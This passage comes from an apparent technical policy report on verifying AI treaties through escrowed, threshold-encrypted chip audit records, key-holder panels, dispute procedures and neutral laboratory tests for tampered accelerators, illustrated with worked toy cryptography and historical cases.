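| Holder 2 | 7 + z | 8 | 9 | 10 | 4⁷ = 8 |
| Holder 3 | 8 + 9z | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4⁸ = 9 |
| Combined | 6 + 3z | 9 | 1 | 4 | 16 × 8 × 9 = 2 |

The holders' shares are 9, 1 and 4, and the public key is 2. The secret key is 6, but no holder has seen it or the combined line.

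The chip now wraps a record key, for which the number 3 stands in here. It picks the random number 5 and computes two values:

- 4⁵ = 12
- 3 × 2⁵ = 96, which leaves 4

The wrapped key is therefore (12, 4). Someone who had the secret key could compute 12⁶ = 9 and divide 4 by 9 to get the message back. Holders 1 and 3 can reach the same 9 without the secret key:

- Holder 1 computes 12⁹ = 4.
- Holder 3 computes 12⁴ = 13.
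- Holder 1's Lagrange weight is 3/2, which is 7 modulo 11, because 2 × 7 = 14 leaves 3.
- Holder 3's weight is −1/2, which is 5, because 2 × 5 = 10 is the same as −1.
- Together they get 4⁷ × 13⁵ = 8 × 4 = 32, which leaves 9.

Dividing 4 by 9 modulo 23 recovers the record key, 3, because 9 × 3 = 27 leaves 4. The method works because the weights rebuild the secret key, 6, inside the exponent, where nobody sees it: 7 × 9 + 5 × 4 = 83, which leaves 6 modulo 11.

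To learn holder 1's share from the answer 4, a spy would have to find which power of 12 leaves a remainder of 4. With only 11 possibilities, this takes seconds. Real systems typically have around 2²⁵⁶ possibilities, too many for any ordinary computer to try.

The holders never need to see the record. They can send their answers directly to the authorized reader, which might be a sealed device that releases only an agreed yes or no. *Tandem* (2018), a system for protecting users' keys with the help of a central server, has a two-party version in which the server helps decrypt a message without gaining access to the decrypted text. The user can also disguise the request so that it doesn't reveal to the server which message is being decrypted.

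### Catching a false answer from a key holder

A holder who wants to protect an ally could send a wrong number. If holder 1 returned 3 instead of 4, the calculation would give a record key of 12. The record would then be unreadable, and investigators might blame the owner.

Threshold systems therefore let each holder prove that its answer is correct. *A New Distribution Version of Boneh-Goh-Nissim Cryptosystem* (2019) uses a definition in which every holder's partial decryption comes with a proof of its validity. For ElGamal, the proof relies on a public check value for each holder. If the holders also publish 4 raised to the slope of each secret line, anyone can compute holder 1's check value, 4⁹ = 13, without learning the 9.

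Holder 1 must now show that the same secret exponent turns 4 into 13 and 12 into 4:

1. Holder 1 picks a random number, 2, and sends 4² = 16 and 12² = 6.
2. The checker replies with a random challenge, 3.
3. Holder 1 computes 2 + 3 × 9 = 29, which leaves 7 modulo 11, and sends the 7.
4. The checker confirms that 4⁷ equals 16 × 13³ (both leave 8) and that 12⁷ equals 6 × 4³ (both leave 16).

If holder 1 had returned the false answer 3, the check would fail at the last comparison, because 6 × 3³ leaves a remainder of 1 instead of 16. The random number hides the share. A dishonest holder could pass only by guessing the challenge in advance, a chance of one in 11 here and practically zero with the large numbers used in real systems.

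### Checking the escrow before any dispute

These proofs guarantee that the panel can open whatever the owner put in escrow. It is harder to know in advance whether the contents will be useful. A dishonest owner could store random bytes in place of the wrapped key, and if nobody checked, the fraud would be discovered only in a dispute years later, when the owner would blame a faulty chip.

A similar problem affected the Clipper chip, an encryption device that the US government promoted in the 1990s. A trusted third party would keep copies of the keys needed to decrypt users' communications and give them to police with legal authorisation. A researcher found that users could attach a false escrow field that still passed the receiving chip's check, which let them use the encryption without giving police access. Industry and some American allies resisted key escrow, and the government abandoned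 it in 2000.

Verifiable encryption is a stronger check. The chip publishes a commitment to *K* and attaches a proof that the wrapped key contains the same *K*. The proof works much like holder 1's and reveals nothing about *K*. The archive can check the proof as soon as the record arrives and raise an alarm within the hour if it fails.

A valid proof does not show that the record is accurate, because false firmware could invent a harmless record and encrypt it correctly. Zero-knowledge proofs could establish more, for example that the encrypted total of operations is below a treaty limit. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) translates arms treaty limits into a cryptographic framework of this kind, in which each side can challenge the other's earlier commitments and see selected parts of its inventory. But a proof about the chip's operations would still depend on the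 firmware's count.

Opening randomly chosen records is a mathematically simpler way to check the escrow. *Tandem*'s server picks half of a batch of ciphertexts and makes the user show how each one was made, so a cheating user must prepare at least half of them honestly to pass. An owner could open records for inspectors in the same way, without involving the panel, if the chip also gave the owner *K* and the random number it used for wrapping. In the worked example, the owner would disclose 3 and 5, and the inspector would repeat the encryption and compare the result with (12, 4). The inspector could then decrypt the record and compare it with the declared work.

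Both sides should choose the test records by a joint random draw, after the hashes have reached the server. If 1% of the records are bad, opening 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. If only one of a day's 240,000 records is bad, the chance of finding it is 1 in 800. Test openings can catch an owner who cheats routinely but will probably miss a single bad record, whereas the archive can check an encryption proof on every record. Each test also shows inspectors a real record, so the tests would count towards any limit on disclosures.

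### Proving that no record is missing

Owners could also leave records out. Philippe, Glaser and Felten addressed a similar problem in *A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (2019). Under their proposal, North Korea would commit to a full list of its nuclear sites at the start of negotiations but reveal them one by one. The list is a Merkle tree with a fixed place for each of the 151,200 points on a map grid, spaced about a mile apart. Each place holds a commitment either to a site or to "nothing here". If the United States suspected an undeclared site, North Korea could open only the commitment for that location to show whether it had declared the site.

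Giving each log entry a fixed place makes it possible to prove that an entry is absent. For AI chips, each place would stand for one chip and one hour. A year of hourly records from 10,000 accelerators would fill 87.6 million places, and a proof about any one would need 27 hashes, or 864 bytes. The data centre's server would write "no record" for any hour in which a chip sent nothing, and the owner would have to explain each gap at the time. Philippe and colleagues also suggest that the declaring state sign a new commitment each period and include a hash of the previous one, which would bind the owner to its entire history.

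The tree shows that a record exists for every hour, but a record can leave out half of what the chip did in that hour. Investigators would still need independent measurements of power and traffic to catch this.

### Renewing shares and replacing holders

A panel may have to protect its key for years, which gives thieves more time to steal it. Brandão and Peralta (2026), in *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes*, ask designers to consider an adversary who corrupts one key holder after another. In the worked example, a spy who stole holder 1's share in 2027 and holder 3's in 2031 would have the whole key.

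The holders can prevent this by changing their shares without changing the key. They jointly generate a random line that passes through zero, such as 4z, and add its values to their shares. The shares 9, 1 and 4 become 2, 9 and 5. The new line is 6 + 7z, so the secret key is still 6, the public key is still 2, and all the old records can still be opened. An old share is useless with a new one. Holder 1's old 9 and holder 3's new 5 give 7 × 9 + 5 × 5 = 88, which leaves 0 instead of 6. A spy would have to steal two shares between one renewal and the next. The holders also have to erase their old shares, and nobody can prove that they kept no copies.

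When a holder leaves, the others can issue shares to a successor in a similar way, but two former holders who kept their old shares could still combine them and decrypt everything. The survey of encryption under multiple keys describes a more thorough remedy, which is to generate a new panel key and re-encrypt all the data. This would protect the archive, but a government that had already copied the old files could still open them with the old shares.

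It would be safer to give the panel a new key pair every month, use it only for that month's records, and have the holders destroy their shares a year later. This would make every copy of those records unreadable, including copies nobody knows about. In a two-of-three panel, at least two holders have to destroy their shares for this to work. Losing two shares by accident would also make the records unreadable, so the panel's rules have to guard against it.

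### Records that must stay secret for decades

A large quantum computer would defeat all of these precautions. ElGamal relies on the difficulty of working backwards from a power to its exponent, which a quantum computer could do quickly. It could compute the secret key, 6, from the public key, 2, without help from any key holder, even if the shares had been destroyed. A spy agency could copy the archive today and decrypt it once such a computer exists.

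Quantum computers threaten the encrypted records less than the wrapped keys. Brandão and Peralta treat AES-256, a standard method for encrypting data with a single secret key, as resistant to quantum attack. But they warn that publishing an elliptic-curve commitment to such a key would make the whole scheme vulnerable again. Proofs in verifiable encryption depend on a commitment to *K*, so designers would have to avoid the elliptic-curve kind.

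Signatures are less of a worry than keeping the records secret, which has to last much longer. If someone forged a record decades later, the hashes already on the inspectors' server would expose the forgery.

In October 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets American encryption standards, published its plan for moving to quantum-resistant methods, *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026). The plan deprecates the older RSA and elliptic-curve methods after 2030 at all approved key sizes (Ivezic, *NIST IR 8547 Final*, 2026). NIST plans to disallow them by 2035. The replacement for exchanging keys is ML-KEM, which relies on mathematical problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). NIST chose a backup with different mathematics, HQC, in March 2025, but had not finished the standard by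 October 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026).

These standards assume that one party holds the secret key. Versions that let a panel share the key are at an earlier stage. NIST invited proposals for threshold schemes in January 2026, and by October it had heard three rounds of preliminary presentations. Several of the 60 proposals it lists would give a group quantum-resistant decryption. Adamas and Amber use lattices, THQC splits decryption for HQC, and Kea uses isogenies, which are maps between elliptic curves. NIST moved its deadline for complete submissions from 19 October 2026 to after the third round. It is collecting reference material for future recommendations and expects an initial report in about 2027. A treaty signed that year would therefore probably have no standard for joint decryption to follow.

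Splitting ML-KEM is difficult because the full method includes hashing steps that are computationally demanding to perform jointly. Brandão and Peralta therefore concentrate on its inner encryption step. They note that this step does not have the same security properties as the full method. In particular, it does not protect against someone who submits malformed ciphertexts and learns about the secret key from the answers. A dishonest owner could try this on the panel, so the holders should refuse to process any wrapped key that has not passed its checks.

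Recent discoveries make the choice of method more urgent. In December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers testing their unreleased models had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's quantum-resistant standards, and both companies now intend to move their own systems to quantum-resistant methods by the middle of 2027. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that American agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the agencies did not name the affected methods. Choosing ElGamal for a treaty now would be risky, even if nobody ever built a large quantum computer.

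Lattices may not be entirely safe either. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published four papers on a quantum algorithm that attacks some lattice problems, although the attack is impractical at real key sizes. A panel could protect itself by using two methods at once. The chip would split *K* into two random parts, both needed to recover it, and wrap each part with a different method, so a spy would have to break both. Philippe and colleagues suggest a similar approach for hashes. Each country names a hash function it trusts, and the combination stays secure as long as any one of those functions does.

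The chip could also avoid public-key encryption by splitting each *K* with Shamir's method and sending one share to each holder, encrypted with AES-256 under a key the chip and holder already have in common. Fewer shares than the threshold reveal nothing about *K*, even to someone with a quantum computer. For 10,000 accelerators, each holder would store about 2.8 gigabytes of shares a year. There would be no master key to steal, and a panel could still open one hour at a time. The chip would have to replace and erase its keys regularly, as in a forward-secure log, or a thief who broke into it could decrypt older shares. Inspectors would also need test openings to catch a chip that sends inconsistent shares. For records that must stay secret for decades, this may be the better design until NIST's work is further along.

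### The danger of a new target

*Keys under doormats* makes the best-known case against escrow. Abelson and colleagues argue that escrow creates a concentrated target, because whoever steals the escrow keys can read everything the police could. Escrow also undoes a major security improvement in modern communication systems, which delete each temporary key after use so that a later theft exposes little of the past. Old messages instead stay at risk for as long as the escrow key exists.

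Abelson and colleagues report that for ten months in 2004 and 2005, unknown people used the police access built into a Greek telephone switch to listen in on 100 senior members of the government, including the prime minister. They also report that when the US National Security Agency tested switches built for lawful wiretapping, it found security problems in all of them.

Supporters of a treaty could reply that audit records are narrower than private communications and need to exist for a much shorter time. Investigators could also work more slowly than police, with a treaty panel taking a week over each request if necessary. Abelson and colleagues acknowledge that security engineers would normally keep such valuable keys offline or split them among several holders, and that only the police's need for speed makes this impractical. The panel would also work openly, so engineers could test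 the system with the owners' knowledge, whereas police access has to be tested in secret. The system would cover a few chip models instead of millions of apps.

The points about speed and openness are persuasive, but narrowness is a weaker defence. The Greek system was also narrow, giving access only to calls through a regulated telephone switch, and the spies still got what they wanted. The strength of the narrowness argument depends entirely on which fields the treaty puts in the record.

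Limiting how long the records can be opened helps only if the parties accept losing access to older ones. Abelson and colleagues point out that if police want to look back one year, a year of data is at risk. With monthly keys that the holders destroy after a year, a thief who steals enough shares for one month gets 7.2 million records from 10,000 accelerators, and one who steals enough for every month still in force gets about 88 million. But if a whistleblower reports a secret training run three years after it happened, the panel can no longer open the records, so treaty parties will be tempted to keep the keys longer.

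The likely thieves are also more capable than ordinary criminals. The governments with the strongest interest in reading a rival's records would appoint some of the key holders. Abelson and colleagues asked in 2015 whether the United States and China could ever agree on one escrow agent, and whether both would have to approve each request. Threshold decryption can enforce joint approval, but it cannot stop enough key holders from secretly agreeing to open records without permission.

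Cryptographers have proposed limiting the damage by making each opening require a long computation, even with the right keys. If one machine needed a day for each record, 35 machines could open the 35 records from the neighbouring accelerators in a day, but opening 88 million would take about 240,000 machine-years. This would make mass reading much harder for a corrupt panel, though faster computers would weaken the protection over time.

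The reply therefore works for records that reveal little, such as running hours and total operations, but not for weight snapshots and detailed traffic. For the more revealing data, the treaty could use commitments alone, as Philippe and colleagues do, so that thieves would have no central store to attack. But the owner could then refuse to open a record or claim that a fire had destroyed it. The treaty could treat any failure to open a record as a violation, but this would occasionally punish an owner who really had a fire.

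## Who holds the decryption keys

Suppose the leaking cooling part is in a data centre in state A, and investigators want to open the records of the seven neighbouring accelerators. If A can block the decryption, it will do so when guilty and end the inquiry, but if it can't, other states can read its records without its consent, perhaps on a pretext. Threshold decryption lets the treaty parties decide how many key holders must agree and who appoints them, but it does not remove this dilemma.

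The main proposals for verifying AI treaties say little about that decision. Koopmanschap and Barten assess technical feasibility and leave out sovereignty and the institutions that would settle disputes. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* leaves out collective decision-making. Aarne and Petrie come closer in an appendix on who should approve new rules for FlexHEG chips. They expect each major state to want a veto, because the others could otherwise agree on rules aimed at it. But a state might accept a system without vetoes if it were unsure whether it would be the target.

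### Possible custodians

The best argument for leaving the keys with the owner is that the owner already has the data, so giving anyone else a key only adds another person who might leak it. This arrangement works well when the owner wants to clear its name, but an owner with something to hide can refuse to decrypt the data or say it has lost the key.

Two rival states could hold the keys jointly, so that neither can open anything without the other. They would not have to trust a third party, and each would have a strong motive to guard its share. In *Prepositioned Shared Secret and/or Shared Control Schemes*, Simmons describes this as the simplest form of treaty control, in which each party has its own team and neither team can substitute for the other. But if one of the two states is the accused, it can always block decryption by withholding its share. The two rivals could also agree to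 open a third country's records over its objections.

If an international body held the keys, the accused state could not veto decryption. The body could employ trained staff under a duty of confidentiality and answer a request within days. However, an attacker would only have to subvert one organisation. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* assumes that states might spend billions of dollars on defeating verification, and bribing or threatening a few officials would cost far less.

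Neutral states gain less from either rival's secrets, and several key holders in different countries are harder to subvert than one institution. But few countries are likely to be neutral about AI. A state that buys its chips from one rival may hesitate to vote against it, and its security services may be weaker than either rival's.

A mixed panel can prevent any of these groups from acting alone, and their distrust of one another becomes a safeguard. Aarne and Petrie suggest letting a bloc of smaller states act as one collective approver, which would give those states a reason to join the treaty. How well the panel protects anyone depends on its voting rule.

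### A panel of seven

Suppose A appoints two holders, its rival B appoints two, and neutral bodies appoint three. If each holder is available 90% of the time, independently of the others, then all seven are available 47.8% of the time (0.9⁷) and exactly six are available 37.2% of the time (7 × 0.9⁶ × 0.1). A panel that needs six of its seven holders can therefore act 85.0% of the time.

| Holders required | Who can open A's records without A | Chance that the panel can act | Chance if both of A's holders refuse |
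|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | Any four of the other five | 99.7% | 91.9% |
| 5 | All of the other five | 97.4% | 59.0% |
| 6 | Nobody | 85.0% | 0% |

The last column matters most, because investigators need the panel mainly when A does not want to cooperate. A five-holder rule looks almost as reliable as a four-holder rule until A refuses, but then it fails if any of the other five holders is ill or unwilling.

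A threshold of four would let A and B together open a third country's records without any neutral holder. With a threshold of five, they would need at least one neutral. With six, any two holders could block decryption, including two neutrals with no secrets at stake. Any group able to block decryption could also make the records permanently unreadable by destroying its shares.

High thresholds also need care when the holders create the key. *REACTIVE* (Benaloh, Naehrig and Pereira), a paper on the trustees who hold keys in electronic elections, describes an attack on a common method of joint key generation. A cheating trustee who publishes last can choose numbers that give it the entire secret key, and the honest trustees' checks still pass. In a six-of-seven panel, two cheats would be enough, because five honest holders have too few shares to catch them. A rule meant to protect A from B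 could therefore let B's two holders read everything without anyone else's help. To prevent this, each holder can commit to its numbers before seeing anyone else's, or prove that it knows the secrets behind them.

### Holders with the same employer

Two holders from A are unlikely to act independently, because they take instructions from the same government and a war or a change of law would affect both at once. Aarne and Petrie expect states to make their representatives vote as a bloc. If each state's two holders are always available or unavailable together, the panel works like one with five members, two of whom have double votes. It can then act 98.5% of the time if four holders are required, 94.0% if five are, and 78.7% if six are.

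The neutral holders may be less independent than they look. Benaloh and colleagues report that election trustees typically all use identical software and press the buttons they are told to press. Even expert trustees usually have to use hardware and software from a single source. A corrupted program could show the trustees what they expect to see while leaking their secrets. If all seven members of an AI panel used the same program, a thief would need to subvert only its supplier instead of four or more holders.

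Ideally, election trustees would choose their own devices and software, but Benaloh and colleagues know of no current election system where they do. Governments have more money and expertise than election volunteers, so a treaty could reasonably require each group of key holders to write its own software from a common specification.

### Rules that name the groups

A simple threshold counts how many key holders agree, regardless of who appointed them. Simmons (1990), in *How to (Really) Share a Secret*, proposes rules that also set how many must agree from each group. For example, a treaty could require two members of a Russian team and two of an American team to approve an action, so neither team can act alone. Each group can hold one part of the key and split that part among its members.

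For the panel of seven, such a rule might require one holder from A, one from B and two of the three neutrals. Each rival would keep its veto, and the panel could still act with one holder absent from every group. If absences are independent, the panel could act 95.3% of the time, compared with 85.0% under the six-holder rule. However, a thief would need only four shares instead of six, and a single traitor on A's team could supply A's consent. If each rival appointed three holders and two from every group had to agree, the panel could act 91.8% of the time, and it would take two traitors to supply A's consent.

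A treaty that gives the accused no veto can also use named groups. It could require any four holders that include two neutrals. B and two neutrals could open A's records, but A and B could not open a third country's records by themselves.

Simmons also describes shares that are useless until someone sends one more piece of information. In the example, a commander gives shares to the 12 officers of a missile battery in peacetime. Even all 12 cannot launch a missile until the commander sends the missing piece in a crisis. Then any two can. For an AI treaty, a court could keep the missing piece and release it only after approving a request. Different pieces can make the same shares reveal different secrets, so the court could unlock one month of records without the rest.

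This would stop even seven corrupt holders from reading records secretly. But the court could block every inquiry or lose the piece it holds. The treaty parties would also argue about the judges' nationalities as much as about those of the key holders.

### The internet's root key

People from many countries already share control of an important key for the internet. The Domain Name System translates names, such as those of websites, into numerical addresses. An extension called DNSSEC adds signatures so that computers can detect forged answers, and trust in these signatures starts from a single root key. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), by a community representative who takes part, describes the ceremonies at which this key is used. The key is stored in tamper-resistant modules that never connect to a network and can destroy it if someone tampers with them.

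Activating the key normally takes the credentials of three of seven officers, according to BTW Media's *DNSSEC key rollover and the governance of irreversible mistakes*. Recovering certain master material from backup takes five of seven other holders. Different people control access to the safes and the hardware. A month or two before each ceremony, the company Verisign prepares a file of the public keys to be signed for the next quarter. Verisign staff and external auditors attend the ceremony, and IANA publishes the scripts, audit logs and photographs in *DNSSEC Information*.

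An AI panel could copy much of this arrangement. If holders kept their key shares at home, they could decrypt a record by exchanging a few messages. The root key's officers have to enter a guarded room, and the panel could require the same by keeping its devices in one, preferably in a neutral country. It could also set separate rules for everyday use and disaster recovery, and tell holders weeks in advance exactly which records they would open, so they had time to object.

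But the ceremonies produce signatures that everyone wants and expose nobody's secrets, so participants have little reason to refuse and the public can watch. An AI panel opening a record would have to keep the contents private, and the accused state might well object. The root key shows that shared custody can work routinely, but it offers little guidance on what to do if a participant refuses.

### A cryptographers' election that nobody could count

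In 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research (IACR) could not decrypt the result of its own election. Its members voted for three directors and four officers between 17 October and 16 November, according to Turner's *Leading Encryption Body Cancels Vote After Losing Encryption Key*. The voting system, Helios, encrypted the ballots, and all three trustees had to help decrypt the result, but one of them, Moti Yung, had lost his key. The association called this "an honest but unfortunate human mistake", declared the election void and ran it again from 21 November to 20 December.

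Yung resigned as a trustee, and the association introduced written procedures and a rule that any two of three trustees could decrypt. According to heise online's *WTF*, the cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than locking themselves out. The new rule reduces the risk of a lockout, but readers commenting on Schneier's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key* (2025) pointed out that two trustees could now collude, which the old rule was meant to prevent. One suggested requiring three of five trustees.

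Requiring three of five trustees looks better than both of the association's rules. If each trustee is available 90% of the time, enough trustees would be available 99.1% of the time, compared with 72.9% when all three of three are required and 97.2% when two of three are. Three people would still have to collude to read the votes early. However, the association would need to find two more reliable people, and a thief would have more shares to choose from.

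Backups can also prevent a lockout. Benaloh and colleagues suggest that three trustees sitting around a table each give a copy of their key to the person on their left. Any two of them then have all three keys. The software can be short enough for a knowledgeable trustee to check during the ceremony, which is much harder with full threshold key generation. However, each copy could also be stolen.

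An AI panel needs more protection against lost keys than an election does, because investigators cannot rerun the night when the cooling part leaked, whereas the IACR could ask its members to vote again. The panel must also distinguish loss from refusal. The IACR's election page showed that two trustees had delivered their part and one had not, but not why. Nobody seems to have doubted Yung's explanation, but in a dispute between rival states, a lost key would be a convenient excuse. A treaty could provide that a loss is excused only if the holder reported it before the request, and that any later report from the accused state counts as a refusal.

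### Recordings that Iran withheld

In February 2021, Iran began restricting the IAEA's access to its nuclear sites under a law passed in December 2020. The IAEA (2021) objected that Iran could not change the agreed arrangements unilaterally. On 21 February, the two sides reached an understanding that let the agency continue necessary monitoring for up to three months. The agency's equipment kept recording, but the agency could not see the data.

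After 23 February, the IAEA had no access to data from its enrichment monitors and electronic seals and could only estimate how much nuclear material Iran had (Associated Press, *UN watchdog*, 2021). It also lacked recordings from equipment that monitored centrifuges (CBS News, *U.N. atomic watchdog says it hasn't had access to key Iran data*). On 24 May, both sides agreed to store the data for another month, until 24 June (IAEA, 2021).

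A seal that reliably records every opening is of little use if inspectors cannot read it. Still, the understanding with Iran was better than switching the equipment off, because the recordings preserved a chance of settling the questions later. The short extensions were a weakness because each deadline required another negotiation, in which Iran could ask for something in return.

With escrowed records, an accused state could refuse to decrypt but could not erase the outside copies. It could still delay until the holders were due to destroy the relevant month's key, so a formal request should stop them from destroying any key the request covers. For a similar problem, with firmware that expires unless states approve a new version, Aarne and Petrie propose letting a majority, or even a single state, extend the old version. Preserving a key reveals nothing, so a request from one holder could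 be enough to preserve it.

Domestic politics can also override an agreement. Iran's parliament complained to the judiciary that the understanding was "a clear violation of the law", according to Crisis Group. A state's key holders might face prosecution for complying with the treaty. Before receiving any key shares, each party should therefore pass a law that allows its holders to cooperate, although a later parliament could repeal it.

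### Making each opening accountable

A panel also has to show that it opens only what it should. American courts face this problem with surveillance orders. These often remain sealed, and the companies involved are forbidden to tell the people under surveillance. *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) mentions a judge's proposal to publish a cover sheet with a few facts about each case. The paper's own system goes further by having judges, police and companies publish commitments to their actions and prove that these actions are consistent, without revealing the details. They also jointly compute public statistics without disclosing individual cases. In tests, the system was efficient enough for the whole federal judiciary.

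An AI panel could adapt this as follows:

1. Investigators write a request with their grounds for suspicion, the chips and hours concerned, and the question they want to answer. For the leaking cooling part, it would list seven chips, five hours each, and ask whether any of them exchanged traffic with the accelerator that was supposedly off.
2. They publish a salted hash of the request in a log before any holder acts. The public can see that a request exists, but not whom it concerns.
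3. The chip's owner and the developer whose model it ran have a few days to object. They have no veto, but they might point out that the question does not require users' data.
4. Each holder signs its decision and applies its share only to the 35 wrapped keys on the list.
5. After an agreed delay, the investigators show the request to all treaty parties, who can check it against the hash.

The log could also include monthly totals of requests, opened records and refusals. If a state's rivals started requesting far more records than usual, everyone would see the rise without learning anything about a particular chip. Written grounds for each request would make it harder to keep asking about the same chip until something useful turned up.

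None of this reveals a decryption that the holders left out of the log. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) describes accountability as a way to obtain undeniable cryptographic proof of misbehaviour. A holder's false answer provides such proof because it fails its check, but four holders can secretly decrypt a record without leaving any, because decryption doesn't change the encrypted file.

Sealed devices could make secret decryption harder. For states that approve chip firmware, Aarne and Petrie suggest keeping each state's signing key in a device that numbers everything it signs. A key holder's device could number its answers in the same way. If four holders open the 35 records, each counter should advance by 35, for a total of 140. If the total is 144, the four have probably opened one more record than the request allowed. The counters are useless once holders have extracted their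 shares from the devices.

Cryptographers have also designed threshold systems that can catch holders who sell access. Suppose several holders combine their shares into a program that decrypts any record, and sell it to a spy agency. Investigators who obtain the program can feed it specially made test records and identify at least one of the sellers from its output. This might deter such sales, but it would not expose a group that read one record and told no one.

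### When a state refuses

If refusing to decrypt carried no penalty, every guilty state would refuse. Courts deal with similar behaviour through adverse inference. When a party withholds evidence it controls without a good excuse, the court may conclude that the evidence would have harmed that party's case. Courts do this partly because an innocent party would usually want to show the evidence, and partly because nobody should benefit from hiding it.

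A refusal is stronger evidence of cheating when innocent states rarely refuse. Suppose investigators start out thinking there is a 10% chance that A has cheated, and a guilty state always refuses. In 1,000 cases, 100 states would be guilty and 900 innocent. If 5% of the innocent states refuse, that adds 45 refusals to the 100 from guilty states, so a refusal raises the probability that A has cheated to 69%. If half of the innocent states refuse, that adds 450, and the probability rises only to 18%.

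Innocent refusals may be common in data centres that also do military work. A may have run an intelligence program on the neighbouring accelerators that night, unrelated to the treaty or the repair. Distrust of inspectors can also be sincere. SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms control, reports that the Soviet Union regarded attempts to verify military activities without disarmament as equivalent to espionage, and sees little reason to doubt that the Soviets believed this. Petrie and colleagues warn that current approaches to verifying AI development could require enough transparency to compromise national security.

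A treaty can make innocent refusals rarer by limiting what the records contain, since a state has few good reasons to hide whether a chip was switched on. The treaty could also require a state that refuses to offer an alternative, such as readings from the rack's power meter or a sealed device that decrypts the records and outputs only yes or no. If the state rejects every reasonable alternative, its claim that it refused for military reasons becomes much less convincing.

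The treaty could, without finding a state guilty, count every hour the state refuses to explain as an hour of full-speed training and add it to the state's declared total. At the 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second used earlier, six hours on one accelerator is about 8.6 × 10¹⁸ operations, less than a millionth of a 10²⁵ limit, so keeping those hours secret would barely change the state's total. Thirty hidden days on 10,000 accelerators is about 1.04 × 10²⁵ operations, which exceeds the limit. A real treaty would have to use the highest speed the chips can reach. This method does not cover a stolen key or a copied model, so the state would also have to replace the keys of any chip it refused to explain.

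The accuser, B, may also have reasons to refuse. If the panel needs six of seven holders, B can keep A under suspicion for years by refusing to open records that would clear A. Only refusals by A's own holders should therefore count against A. The owner should also get a wrapped copy of each record key. The operator with the leaking cooling part could then show investigators the neighbours' records without asking B.

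If the panel opens records only after an accusation, it may never open any. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets states demand a challenge inspection of another state, but none has taken place, according to Baker and colleagues, who cite a 2021 source. States may think such a demand is too hostile, or fear that they would face one in return. If the panel also opened a few randomly chosen records every month, a request to open one would look less like an accusation, and a holder who had lost a key share would find out before it was needed in a dispute.

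## Neutral testing laboratories

Logs and workload records cannot show whether someone altered an accelerator with a broken seal. A neutral laboratory could check the chip's hardware and firmware for changes without damaging it, mostly by comparing it with reference chips. The owner should clear the model weights and users' data before the chip reaches the laboratory. Even a thorough examination may not show whether a technician copied a cryptographic key, because copying can leave no trace.

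Some of the evidence doesn't need a special laboratory. The old cooling part holds no secrets, so any good engineer could check whether it leaked and whether the damage looks like wear or tampering.

### Tests that leave the chip intact

| Test | What the laboratory sees | Precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Serial numbers and signed answers to random challenges | Measure nothing else while the chip signs |
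| Firmware | The contents of the flash | Remove the operator's passwords, keys and network settings |
| Electrical behaviour | Power draw, timing and leakage current | Destroy or disable the signing keys |
| Known workloads | Speed and results on public test programs | Clear the weights and users' data |
| X-ray images | The package, its wiring and its solder joints | Limit who sees the maker's packaging design |
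| Infrared images | Large blocks of the circuit | Limit who sees the maker's layout |

The laboratory should copy the firmware straight from the flash, because altered firmware might return a clean copy on request. It can then compare the copy's hash with that of the approved version. Settings and logs differ even between genuine chips, so the maker has to specify which parts of the flash should be identical. If those parts match, nobody needs to read the maker's code.

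Altered firmware or extra circuitry can also change how much power a chip draws. Thummala, Winton and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale*, trained a neural network on power readings from unaltered microcontrollers to flag any chip that behaved differently. The method needs no examples of past attacks. They intend it as a middle step between quick functional tests and forensic examinations that take days or weeks per device. However, a microcontroller is far simpler than an accelerator, and nobody appears to have tried the method on a flagged AI chip.

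Power readings are also a risk, because attackers have long used them to extract secret keys. A laboratory that records a chip's power draw while the chip is signing might be able to work out the root key. The laboratory should therefore run the identity test first, with no probes attached. The owner can then have the chip destroy its keys before the electrical tests begin, but would have to install new ones before returning it to service.

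For the workload test, the laboratory runs public programs with random numbers in place of weights, so it learns nothing about any developer's model. (Rerunning the owner's real work is a separate and more sensitive exercise.) The test can miss a hidden circuit that stays inactive until it receives a rare signal. If the signal is one particular 64-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take about 585 years. Altered firmware might also detect the test and behave normally while it runs, much as the software in Volkswagen's diesel cars reduced emissions only during official tests. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (2024), which cites the Volkswagen case, is about finding tampering in arms control instruments. Fuzz testing feeds a device large numbers of unusual inputs, and the differential version looks for differences between devices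 that should respond alike.

X-rays can reveal an added component, a replaced memory stack or a soldered-on wire. They are much less useful for inspecting the circuit itself. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier* (Kowitt, Moore and colleagues, 2026) points out that features of about 50 nanometres are already far too small for ordinary X-ray inspection, and an accelerator has smaller ones. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) cites experiments that produced high-resolution three-dimensional images of circuits without destroying them, but imaging a whole accelerator this way would be a much larger task. X-rays can also disturb flash memory, so the laboratory should copy the firmware first.

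Silicon lets some infrared light through, so a camera can photograph the circuit from behind once the cooling plate is removed. The light's wavelength, roughly a thousandth of a millimetre, limits the detail. The images could confirm that the large blocks are in the right places, but they would not show a dozen extra transistors. Finding those would require opening the package.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates checking chips for tampering as easy, provided the chips had good tamper-evident features to begin with, but most of the tests above are for chips that lacked them.

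### Finding a trustworthy reference chip

Nearly every test depends on the reference chip. Thummala and colleagues warn that interpreting images without a trusted baseline is subjective and prone to error. *Reference-Free EM Validation Flow for Detecting Triggered Hardware Trojans* (2026) describes such a baseline as impractical to obtain in today's global supply chains and explores ways to do without one.

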